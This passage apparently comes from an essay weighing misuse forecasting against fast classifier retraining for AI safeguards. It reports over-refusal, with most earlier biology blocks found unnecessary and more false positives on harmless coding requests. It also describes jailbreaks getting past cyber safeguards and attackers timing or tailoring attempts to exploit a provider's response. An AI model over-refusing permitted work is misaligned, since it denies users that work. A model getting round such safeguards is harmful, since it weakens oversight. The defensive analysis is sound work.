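Anthropic's experience shows that precautions can affect many legitimate queries. Two months after Fable 5's launch, the company changed its biology classifier. In testing, the change cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic had expected to block too many queries, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the cost-loss model, a very large loss (L) justifies acting even at a very low probability.

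Researchers at Amazon also found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, though some US organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, ordinary users lost the model for almost three weeks over a minor jailbreak. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

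Reviewers who give up weekends for surges that never come will take the next warning less seriously. Roulston and Smith studied this problem for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). They found that when false alarms make people less likely to respond, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than C / L, and that raising it helps most when very confident forecasts are fairly common and people are moderately intolerant of false alarms.

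For example, suppose a security team forecasts a 30% chance of a surge in ten weeks and a 60% chance in another ten. With the provider's costs, acting on a warning gains an average of 4,000 dollars at 30% and 28,000 at 60%:

| Policy | Share of warnings that are false | Warnings that staff follow | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn in all 20 weeks | 55% | 70% | 224,000 dollars |
| Warn only at 60% | 40% | 90% | 252,000 dollars |

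The result depends on the shares of warnings that staff follow, which are invented. If staff followed 85% of warnings under the first policy, warning every time would be better. The team can reduce the problem by giving managers the probability instead of just a warning, because a manager who reads "30%" knows that a surge probably won't happen.

### Fast response as an alternative

A provider might do better to ignore forecasts and react quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this for jailbreaks, arguing that no defence had yet proved invulnerable. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers used these to retrain the classifier that checks users' prompts. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more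 than 240, and that of modified versions the classifier hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Adding the variations lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to 1.3%.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people trying to break its safeguards. Training a new classifier on variations of the earlier half reduced the attacks' success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days. On one set of biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

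Others have since automated more of the process. Piet and colleagues, for example, retrained a detector every week on its own labels. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses in its product. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats on its own, while staff had previously handled three or four a month. But each round starts only after staff have confirmed the threat and collected at least 30 examples, and the time they need to notice it is presumably extra.

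*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically collects newly published jailbreak prompts and write-ups. A provider could use such a system to block a published jailbreak before any of its users tried it. The provider would respond to the same forum posts that a forecaster watches, but would not need to estimate how many people will copy them.

Fast response lowers the value of a forecast because it leaves less loss for preparation to avoid. Suppose that the 80,000 dollars would build up evenly over seven days and that a fast response stops it completely:

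| Fast response takes | Loss that preparing can still avoid | Threshold for preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11,400 dollars | never worthwhile |
| 3 days | 34,300 dollars | 58% |
| 5 days | 57,100 dollars | 35% |
| 7 days | 80,000 dollars | 25% |

A provider that can respond within five days shouldn't prepare at a forecast probability of either 32% or 19%. The result changes if most of the harm comes early. If 80% of the loss fell on the first day, preparing could prevent $64,000 of losses even for a provider that can respond within one day. The threshold for preparing would then be 31%, so the 32% forecast would barely justify it.

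Voice cloning is a feature of this kind, because a criminal can use a single cloned recording for fraud within hours. Grok's image editing was another. Grok had already posted millions of images by the time X restricted the feature, and blocking new requests did not help the people shown in them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fast response alone may be inadequate when a single output can cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how a provider responds might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

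Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons rest on the assumption that a would-be attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed help throughout a 60-day project would have it on 6 to 12 days, but someone who needed a single answer could wait for one of those days. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

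A stronger permanent defence reduces the need for both forecasts and fast responses. In more than 1,700 hours of testing for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), nobody found a jailbreak that consistently extracted detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But this kind of defence covers only the topics its designers chose, and people may still make attempts that fail.

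A quickly trained classifier can't replace reviewers, since attempts may continue after a fix and someone has to check the flags. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisations with tested procedures and designated teams respond better than those that set them up under pressure. A forecast can help a provider decide which week to have engineers on call and approvals arranged, so that a classifier trained in 40 minutes doesn't wait days for deployment.

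### Publishing a forecast

A public forecast could help attackers time their attempts. If the provider announced that it expected twice the usual number of flags in launch week, a distiller might start a campaign then, hoping that reviewers would be too busy to notice. Attacks on software provide some evidence for this, since full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. The launch date will be public anyway, so the forecast would help attackers less than it seems to. The more sensitive details are how many reviewers the provider has, how many flags they can handle and which types of attempt it is least ready for.

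Providers already withhold similar information. Anthropic removed details that could help attackers from the public version of its safeguards report, and the Frontier Model Forum intends to share some tools only through restricted channels.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in developing advanced AI models, partly because people can probe safeguards they can see. After users objected, it made the safeguards visible and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A provider that tightens its limits because of a private forecast should still tell users when a limit affects them, even if it doesn't explain the forecast.

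The provider can keep a forecast private and still let outsiders check it later. On 1 March it could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. It would publish the forecast in April, and anyone could confirm that it matched the code. The text should include a long random string, because otherwise an attacker could guess the wording and try every probability from 0% to 100% until one produced the published code.
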